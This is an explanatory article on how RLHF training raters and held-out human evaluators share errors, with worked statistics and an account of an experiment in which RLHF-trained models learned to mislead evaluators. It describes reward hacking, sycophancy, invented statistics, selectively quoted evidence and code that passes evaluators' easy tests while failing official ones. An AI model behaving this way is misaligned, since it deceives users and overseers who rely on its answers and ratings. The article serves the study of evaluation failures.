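# Shared errors between the people who train a language model and the people who evaluate it

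## How human ratings train a model and then evaluate it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to produce outputs that human raters will probably prefer. People called training raters compare sample answers, and a second program learns to predict their choices. The developer uses those predictions as a reward signal, adjusting the language model until its answers score well. The developer then usually asks people to judge the finished model. Those whose judgments played no part in training are called held-out evaluators.

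The later ratings are a check on the earlier ones only to the extent that the two groups of raters make different mistakes. If both tend to approve the same wrong answers, a model can get higher ratings from both without getting more answers right. How often this happens, and which evaluators would notice, affects how well a rise in human ratings shows that a model has improved.

The standard version of RLHF goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT. RLHF is now one stage among several, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human ratings matter most where a program can't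 do this, as with advice, explanation and manner. Other language models now make some of the comparisons that people once made, though outsiders don't know how many. Lambert writes that the leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks which city is further north, Rome or New York. The model has already learned the general form of an answer by imitating examples that people wrote, and it now produces two candidates. Answer A reads: "New York is further north. You can tell because New York gets heavy snow in winter, while Rome stays mild." Answer B reads: "Rome, by about one degree of latitude." B is correct. A training rater with only a minute and no atlas picks A, because it gives a reason that fits what most people know about the two cities.

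That choice joins many thousands of others. In the InstructGPT project raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairs for each question, and they did this for about 33,000 questions. The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. A reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, r, and the fitting procedure adjusts it so that differences between these numbers predict what raters chose:

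P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss for each recorded choice is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one. If seven raters in ten choose A, the loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.7, which happens when A scores about 0.85 more than B. The calculation does not use the correct answer, such as the actual latitude of Rome. Raters may also choose A without thinking it correct in every respect. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only the better of those on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

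Next comes the optimisation. The language model answers fresh questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Since the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what raters saw, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a question x and an answer y, the algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues maximises

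r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (They also tried a further term that preserves the model's skill at ordinary text prediction.) An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3β. The penalty restrains the model from wandering into strange text. It does little against a wrong answer in fluent, ordinary prose, which the starting model already found quite probable.

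After training, a held-out evaluator, who has never rated anything for this developer, sees the same question with the new model's reply: "New York is further north, which is why its winters are so much colder than Rome's." She thinks of snow in Central Park and marks the answer correct.

### Three verdicts on the same answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The reference label is the best available judgment of an output, from an answer key, a full test suite or experts working without a time limit. It is usually too expensive to collect at scale. The held-out evaluator's rating usually comes from one person with limited time. The training reward is the reward model's score, a cheap automatic substitute for human ratings.

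For the reply about New York, the reference label is "wrong", but the held-out evaluator approves and the training reward is high. These three measures could also disagree in other ways. If the evaluator had a good memory for maps, she would reject the answer, and only the training reward would be mistaken. If her memory were no better but the reward model had learned to mark down short replies through some accident of its data, she would approve a wrong answer that had earned a low reward. That low reward would match the atlas, but only because the reply was short.

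Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. An evaluator who knows the relevant facts will catch this, and the developer can discard the result, but if she shares the raters' false belief, the hacked answer passes as progress. Wen and colleagues concede that misleading the evaluator is harder than raising the training reward, because the learning algorithm has access to the reward but not to the later evaluator's opinion. A habit that scores well with the reward model must therefore also work on someone who took no part in training. They expect that it will, because the reward model's weaknesses come from human raters. If people are swayed by rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their choices will score rhetoric highly, and a language model that learns to supply it will sway later readers too. Their experiment supports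 this for two kinds of task, in which evaluators approved more wrong answers after training than before.

### Why developers bring in new people

The first reason to keep evaluators out of training is that the training reward is unreliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how it fails without paying for large numbers of human ratings, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They fitted a second, proxy reward model to the gold model's labels, optimised against the proxy, and tracked the gold score. With enough optimisation, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such a gap typically comes from padding, fabricated reasoning and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user who needs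 correction or qualification. The survey also reports that refitting the reward model to fresh human feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each time.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran a related test in 2022, which Lambert describes. They split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the language model's score from that reward model no longer appeared in its score from the other. Such tests expose errors that come from a reward model's particular sample or its imperfect fit. They cannot show whether the ratings themselves were right, because they have no standard outside the ratings, real or simulated.

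Fresh human judgment is the obvious remedy for fitting errors, because a person reading an answer does not share the errors the reward model picked up in fitting. If the language model has learned to use an odd phrase that raises its score, a reader will still find the phrase odd. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends this remedy. It warns that a high reward-model score is not enough and calls for held-out human judgments on the final system, together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

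Evaluating a model with new people also guards against the quirks of individual training raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so one person's dislike of exclamation marks could enter the data with no other rater's judgment to offset it. They therefore hired other people from the same vendors who had produced none of the training data. These evaluators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. In another experiment, they divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out.

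OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's public summary of the work, concluded that the models had not "solely overfit to the preferences of our training labelers", and that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree. The evidence supports this conclusion. A drop of less than three percentage points suggests that most of what the reward models had learned was common to raters in general, and people share misconceptions as well as preferences.

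### What new people may share with the old

A shared error is a mistake that two groups of raters tend to make on the same outputs, so their errors are correlated. One example is the mistaken belief that New York is north of Rome. If a stranger evaluates the model instead of the rater who trained it, that rater's personal quirks no longer affect the evaluation, but the stranger is about as likely to hold this belief.

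Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at the thing measured, even on new examples, but the measure is not quite the right one. Held-out evaluators are a good test for overfitting to particular people, but they won't reveal a flaw in how people in general judge answers, because they share it.

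Shared errors can also come from the developer. A rater pool is a group of raters recruited and instructed in the same way, so bad instructions can mislead the whole pool. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed the factors involved and said there was no way to predict the result accurately, although its developers note that the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so the raters may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a new evaluator following the same instructions would tend to reward the same evasions.

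Developers can change the guidance they give raters, as OpenAI did. Its raters prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. This should help with faults that raters can see but had previously let pass, but it will not help a rater who believes that New York is further north to catch that error, however hard they look for falsehoods.

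### Annotators, users and experts

Paid annotators, often hired through a vendor, follow written instructions to judge answers to questions that other people asked. They usually provide the ratings used in training, and in OpenAI's study the held-out evaluators were also paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues note that an annotator who sees only the text of a prompt may misread what its author wanted.

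Users who rate their own conversations know what they wanted. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two replies to their own prompt, as on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. But they are also more likely than a stranger to favor a reply that flatters their opinions. Lambert notes an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should be allowed to judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy. Wen and colleagues add that crowd ratings often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on each, and that companies use such ratings to train, evaluate and advertise their models. In that case, the training raters and the evaluators may be different people from the same crowd.

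Experts know enough to catch errors that annotators and users miss, but they also need time. A programmer with an afternoon and a full set of tests can supply a reference label. With only ten minutes, the same programmer supplies a rating, which is better informed than most but still prone to the mistakes other raters make when they rush.

### Errors and preferences

Much of what raters agree on is legitimate preference, not error. If training raters and held-out evaluators both like a courteous tone, their agreement is a good sign, because a model that learns courtesy has learned something its users want. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Readers will disagree about which is better, and there is no correct answer, as there is to the question of who is president of the United States.

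Disagreement between raters does not prove error either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reports that its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, even though they understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. Random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their paid raters on 38% of the choices about the sentiment of a text and 46% of those about summaries. Some of that gap may be due to carelessness, but some is due to taste, especially where the texts were nearly alike.

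Asking whether a rater would withdraw her choice on learning the facts usually separates errors from preferences. The rater who approved the New York answer would presumably change her mind if shown an atlas, so her approval was an error. Her liking for courtesy is a preference, because such facts would not change it. Length and hedging are harder to classify. A rater may prefer a long answer for its useful detail, or because she infers from its length that the author knows the subject, and only that inference can be mistaken.

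An overall rating does not show whether the rater noticed an error. A rater who prefers a courteous wrong answer to a curt right one may have missed the mistake, or may have seen it and thought it minor. To count shared errors, researchers therefore need questions with reference labels and raters who are asked whether each answer is correct. OpenAI's evaluators gave each InstructGPT answer an overall rating from one to seven and separately recorded whether it contained made-up facts, which at least separates complaints about truth from complaints about manner.

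## What a second group of raters can and cannot detect

A second group of raters that shares some of the first group's mistakes can miss a spurious gain, and simple arithmetic gives the maximum size of that gain.

### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of its quality, an appeal that fools both pools of raters (a plausible reason, say), and an error that belongs to one pool:

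training score = quality + shared appeal + training pool's own error

held-out score = quality + shared appeal + held-out pool's own error

The training pool's own error includes any error from fitting the reward model to the ratings. As an illustration, suppose the three parts vary independently from answer to answer, following bell curves with variances of 1, 1 and 2. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) The training score then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

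A developer now samples 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest training score. This method, called best-of-n sampling, is a simple stand-in for reinforcement learning. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the training score rises by 5.0. Quality contributes 1.25 of that rise, appeal 1.25 and the training pool's own error 2.5, in proportion to their variances.

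Held-out evaluators don't share that last error, so their score rises by only 2.5. Using their score usefully removes half of the apparent gain, but half of the remaining gain is still appeal. Anyone who took the score at face value would think the improvement was twice as large as it was. This can happen even when the two pools aren't very alike. Here, each pool's total error has a variance of 3, of which only 1 is common to both, so their errors correlate at just 1/3.

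### When appeal costs quality

In an answer of fixed length, every sentence of reassurance replaces one that might have held a qualification or correction. In a second illustration, quality has a variance of 1, appeal has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so more appealing answers tend to be worse. Each pool's own error still has a variance of 2. The training score again has a variance of 4, and the best of 100 answers again scores 5.0 higher. However, appeal has risen by 3.1 and quality has fallen by 0.6. Held-out evaluators respond to the sum of the two, so they report a rise of 2.5, exactly as before.

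By design, each pool's scores have a variance of 4 in both examples, and the two pools' scores have a covariance of 2. For bell curves with a given average, these figures fully describe both sets of scores, so a developer could not work out which example she was in, however many ratings she collected from the two pools. The table adds a case with the same scores and no shared appeal.

| | No shared appeal | Appeal unrelated to quality | Appeal at the expense of quality |
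|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of shared appeal | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Covariance of quality and appeal | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Variance of each pool's own error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in training score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rise in held-out score | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Change in quality | +2.5 | +1.25 | −0.6 |

Gao and colleagues derive the proportional rule for a reward that equals true quality plus independent noise. They conclude that if well-behaved independent noise were the only problem, quality would always rise with the reward, only more slowly. In the score model, quality falls only if the covariance between appeal and quality is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of quality, as when the covariance is −1.5 and the variance is 1. Whether real answers meet this condition is an empirical question. Good answers often sound good too, in which case selecting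 for appeal also selects for some quality.

### Verdicts of right and wrong

Many evaluations ask for a verdict instead of a score. Suppose that two raters each misjudge 20% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of items (0.2 × 0.2), and the second rater catches 80% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both are wrong on 12%:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

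Now 60% of the first rater's errors recur in the second, who catches only 40% of them. Neither rater has become less accurate.

The correlated pair also looks better on agreement between raters, a common measure of data quality. The correlated raters agree on 84% of items and the independent raters on 68%, because the correlated raters are more often right together and more often wrong together. A developer who selected raters for agreement, or paid them for it, would prefer the correlated pair.

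### Why more raters do not help

Averaging over more people is the usual cure for unreliable judgment. If k raters make errors of equal variance, and any two of them correlate at r, the average of their ratings is as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent raters. With r = 1/3, ten raters are worth 2.5 independent ones and a hundred are worth 2.94. The figure never reaches three, because averaging shrinks only the errors that differ between people.

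With more held-out evaluators, the developer can therefore measure the 2.5-point rise more precisely, but the rise will be no closer to the true change in quality. Hiring more training raters can make quality better or worse. If the developer averages so many training pools that their separate errors vanish, the training score becomes quality plus appeal. When appeal is unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring of 100 answers then gains 1.8 points of quality instead of 1.25. When appeal comes at the expense of quality, the loss grows from 0.6 to 0.9 points, because the separate errors had weakened the selection for appeal.

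In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared their hired labelers' choices with their own. A single labeler agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the labelers' errors had been independent, three labelers would have reached 81%. The shortfall is an imperfect measure of shared error, because the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a comparable set, so their choices can't be treated as reliably correct.

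Raters who work together may share further errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to a workforce of 1,000, divided into clusters of 200 who work under similar conditions. If errors within a cluster correlate at 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding people to the same five clusters could never raise that figure above 50, but adding a new cluster could. This is a reason to recruit evaluators through a different vendor, although doing so would not help with misconceptions that people hold everywhere. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

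### Errors that lean one way

Averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in the same direction, even if they are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading disturbing material for hours, may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing the supportive answer by 15 percentage points in those cases, the rate at which raters choose it rises by three points across the whole dataset. Correlation between the raters' errors makes this shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

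This is a hypothesis about rater strain, and the evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from ranking model answers. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would test their measures of model output but not the cause. Their point about evaluation does not depend on the hypothesis. If held-out ratings come from the same affected workforce, agreement with them can't reveal the bias.

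There is better evidence that ratings that look careless can be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted an annotator as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, whereas random noise would have left the two averages about equal. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

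PluriHarms has no reference labels, so the result shows that the inconsistent annotators were more lenient but not which group was nearer the truth. Part of the gap may come from the rating scale, since an annotator who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Still, a developer who averaged these ratings on the assumption that errors cancel would get a more lenient standard than the consistent annotators apply. She also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because the annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency.

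Testing raters for consistency also misses some errors. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest. If a whole pool reads an instruction that way, its members will agree with themselves and with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts concern value-laden and ambiguous questions, where people may form an opinion only because someone asked.

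### When optimisation amplifies a bias

A bias in the ratings need not become a habit of the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They start from the answer probabilities that would exactly maximise the RLHF objective. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Now take any property g of an answer, such as agreement with a false belief in the question, scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. Training changes the frequency of that property by

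Cov₀(g, e^(r/β)) / E₀(e^(r/β))

where Cov₀ and E₀ are the covariance and the average over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers carry more of this reward weight, on average, than its correcting ones. Under light optimisation the condition reduces to a gap between two means: agreement spreads if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

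For a yes/no property, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the property's starting frequency. If a model never endorses a false belief, the optimiser has nothing to amplify. If it sometimes does, a slight bias among raters can produce a large change. Suppose that raters choose agreement over correction 53% of the time, which gives agreement an advantage of about 0.12 in reward, and that nothing else in the reward depends on agreement. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by about 11, which would raise its frequency from 30% to 83%. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, so this example shows how much a slight bias can be amplified in principle and does not predict the result of a real training run.

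The same formula applies to any bounded property, so g can be "a held-out evaluator approves" or "the answer is correct". If the reward weight covaries positively with approval and negatively with correctness, training raises the held-out rating and lowers accuracy, whether or not the quantities are normally distributed.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in reward back to the raters. They look at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers earn the higher mean reward if and only if this average is positive. A bare majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive average. For example, raters might pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons, and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the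 flattery is absurd. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative because they reject the absurd flattery so strongly. Under strong optimisation, mean rewards can also be misleading, since a few answers with exceptional rewards come to dominate.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions where a user had either offered a wrong guess or challenged the answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored them. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled n answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As n grew, agreement with the user became more common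 on the questions where supportive answers had scored higher and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

On most questions, then, the reward models scored correction higher. The 30–40% figure is also rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the reward models may have scored the supportive set higher for its assured tone or its length, which the experiment did not control. Some items fit the definition poorly. For example, one is a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue, so there is no error to correct. The reward models were also small compared with commercial systems. The test of direction is more convincing than the percentage because it used answers from a model that was not used to measure the gap.

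Shapira and colleagues also derive, but do not test, the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from increasing. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. To apply it, the developer must know which questions contain a false belief, and raters who share that belief will not identify them.

### What held-out evaluators do catch

New raters have most clearly succeeded at detecting faults that no person would share. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising models against an early version of their reward model, optimising each more heavily than the last, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked them less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. By the end, the reward model's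 predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

The labelers belonged to the project's own workforce, so the test depended more on new judgments than on new people. The reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries and gave useless scores outside it, which anyone who read the new summaries could tell. In the score model, this fault is part of the training pool's own error. The same is true of a bias toward longer summaries that Stiennon and colleagues found in their later reward models. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest of these reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

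The project by Stiennon and colleagues also grew out of a failure that ratings from the same workforce had missed. In OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences, labelers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, until the labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This training removes errors that the researchers can recognise, but it may also teach the labelers the researchers' own mistakes.

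The simulation by Gao and colleagues excludes rater mistakes by design, because the gold score that decides the simulated rater's choices also defines a good answer. In the simulation, reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and larger datasets led to higher gold scores after optimisation. With real raters, more data of the same kind would also reduce fitting errors, which held-out evaluators could have caught anyway, but it would not change the appeal that some bad answers have for both raters and evaluators.

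### Estimating shared error

Ratings alone cannot separate quality from shared appeal, but ratings of items with reference labels can. The developer has members of both pools judge the same labelled outputs without seeing the labels. For each output she records whether each pool's verdict was wrong. With error rates e₁ and e₂, and a share e₁₂ of outputs on which both pools were wrong, the error correlation is

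(e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If each pool misjudges 200 outputs out of 1,000 and they misjudge the same 120, this gives the 0.5 of the earlier example.

She should calculate the correlation between the two pools' errors separately for wrong outputs and right ones. If half the outputs are wrong, and each pool independently approves 40% of the wrong ones and all of the right ones, then each pool errs on 20% of all outputs and both err on 8%. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25, but only because both pools are lenient. For judging a rise in ratings, the more useful number is how often held-out evaluators approve a wrong output that training raters also approved. She can compare it with how often held-out evaluators approve wrong outputs overall, which Wen and colleagues measured before and after training. An estimate based on 100 wrong outputs that training raters approved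 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If training raters approve one wrong output in five, she needs 500 wrong outputs to find those 100.

The sample should include outputs from the model both before and after training. Training moves a model towards whatever its raters reward, so errors that were rare and scattered at first may become common.

Mistakes in the reference labels can hide shared errors or make them appear where there are none. If the experts who supply the labels hold the same misconception as both pools of raters, all three verdicts match and nobody counts an error. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, two flawless raters would appear to have perfectly correlated errors, so the outputs on which both pools contradict the labels are worth re-examining. Outputs with reliable labels also tend to be easy to check, such as arithmetic and short factual answers,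 and an error correlation measured on them may not hold for advice or long explanations.

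## An experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

In a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human evaluation to collect much of the data needed to estimate shared error. In December 2025, three other researchers published an examination of the experiment's code and found faults that limit the conclusions the results can support.

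### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words). Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four original choices to two, the right answer and the wrong answer that had received the most votes. The language model had to choose one and argue for it.

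The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm puzzles. Each puzzle comes with an average of 34 unit tests, each of which runs a program on a particular input and checks its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both starting models were small, with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study. For the programming task, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning.

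### Where the rewards came from

Wen and colleagues used two rewards for reading and one for programming. For the reading-specific reward, they fitted a reward model to human verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY. The verdicts came from an earlier study of debate in which the judges had no time limit.

The Arena reward came from a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where voters judge general chat. These voters were recruited differently from the people who later evaluated the models, and they had different instructions and a different task. This reward therefore provides the experiment's clearest separation between training raters and held-out evaluators.

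No large set of human verdicts existed for APPS, so the researchers built an artificial reward. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded a program when it passed the two easiest APPS tests, the two that most of the starting model's programs could pass. This two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and more closely than actual correctness did (0.49).

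No training raters produced the two-test reward. It imitates the evaluators' habit of testing with easy inputs, so training and evaluation shared a weakness by design. The programming result can therefore show what happens when such a weakness exists, but not that two separately recruited pools of people would share one.

### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial on ten arguments each, they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy and especially those who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they began with 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten after excluding those who cheated or tested carelessly. This screening should have left evaluators who were harder to fool than an unscreened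 group.

Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. They could search the whole passage for a particular quotation, but they did not have time to read all of it. Programmers had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could run it and write tests for it. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

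Each evaluator reported her confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators on the reading task earned $3 for each right verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a right verdict at full confidence and $4 for one at 75%. They earned $2 for saying they were unsure or for a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence.

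Suppose a student thinks a program has an even chance of being right. On average, full confidence in either verdict earns him $5, 75% confidence earns $3, and admitting doubt earns $2. Whatever the odds, full confidence in the likelier verdict pays best. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The scheme is adequate for counting errors, since a right verdict always paid more than a wrong one at the same confidence.

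### Approval rose and correctness barely moved

Training raised approval in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed in any of them.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
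| Two-test (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A developer who looked only at approval would have reported a gain of 6 to 14 points. With the reading-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The error rate counts both the wrong outputs that evaluators approved and the right ones that they rejected. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, the changes in approval and error would together determine each part:

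change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in error) / 2

change in right outputs rejected = (change in error − change in approval) / 2

For programming, wrong programs that evaluators approved grew by about 14 percentage points as a share of all outputs, and right programs that they rejected stayed at the same share. With the Arena reward, approved wrong answers grew by about eight points and rejected right answers fell by one. With the reading-specific reward, approved wrong answers grew by about 11 points and rejected right answers by about five, so evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

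Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the trained model making its mistakes on questions that were harder to judge. They had about 100 such questions in each setting. If each output received one verdict, the rises of 18 to 24 points have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. It is fairly certain that the rate rose, but much less certain by how much.

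### Ruling out careless or unlucky evaluators

A few gullible evaluators could have caused the rise, so the researchers compared each person's error rate on the two models. The rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the reading-specific reward, 76% with the Arena reward and 90% with the two-test reward. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with only ten students.

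The evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained model's answers. On the reading task, they spent the full three minutes on both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the other model's) and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained additional models with rewards based directly on correctness and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. False approval rose much less than with rewards based on human judgment. Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs persuasive therefore depends on what it rewards.

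The control is less informative for reading than for programming. In reading, the model was rewarded for a correct choice regardless of its argument, and the resulting arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often answered "unsure". Rewarding both a correct choice and a good argument might have increased false approval too. In programming, where the program is the whole output, training on correctness made evaluators more confident and better calibrated.

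### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before training, the model already invented evidence for wrong answers, but the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence fit the claim and the arguments defended the same choice throughout. In a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

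Real quotations could mislead as well. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a story, are robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. The evaluator of the starting model's answer noticed that the quoted text did not rule out robots. The evaluator of the trained model's answer thought the quotations were conclusive. Checking that the quotations were genuine would not have caught this error, because they left out evidence from elsewhere in the story.

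In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's. Evaluators also like to look for code that will crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads two places back in a list that may have only one entry, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines.

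The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers usually divide their work into. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the model had learned to pass tests of that kind.

Wen and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't rely on human judgment, with a probe, which is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss wrong outputs that come from ordinary training.

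### What the code revealed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025, later in the ICLR 2026 blog track), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this training was ordinary. They planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and first reran the reading task with the Arena reward. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the original starting model answered B to 88.5% of questions, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

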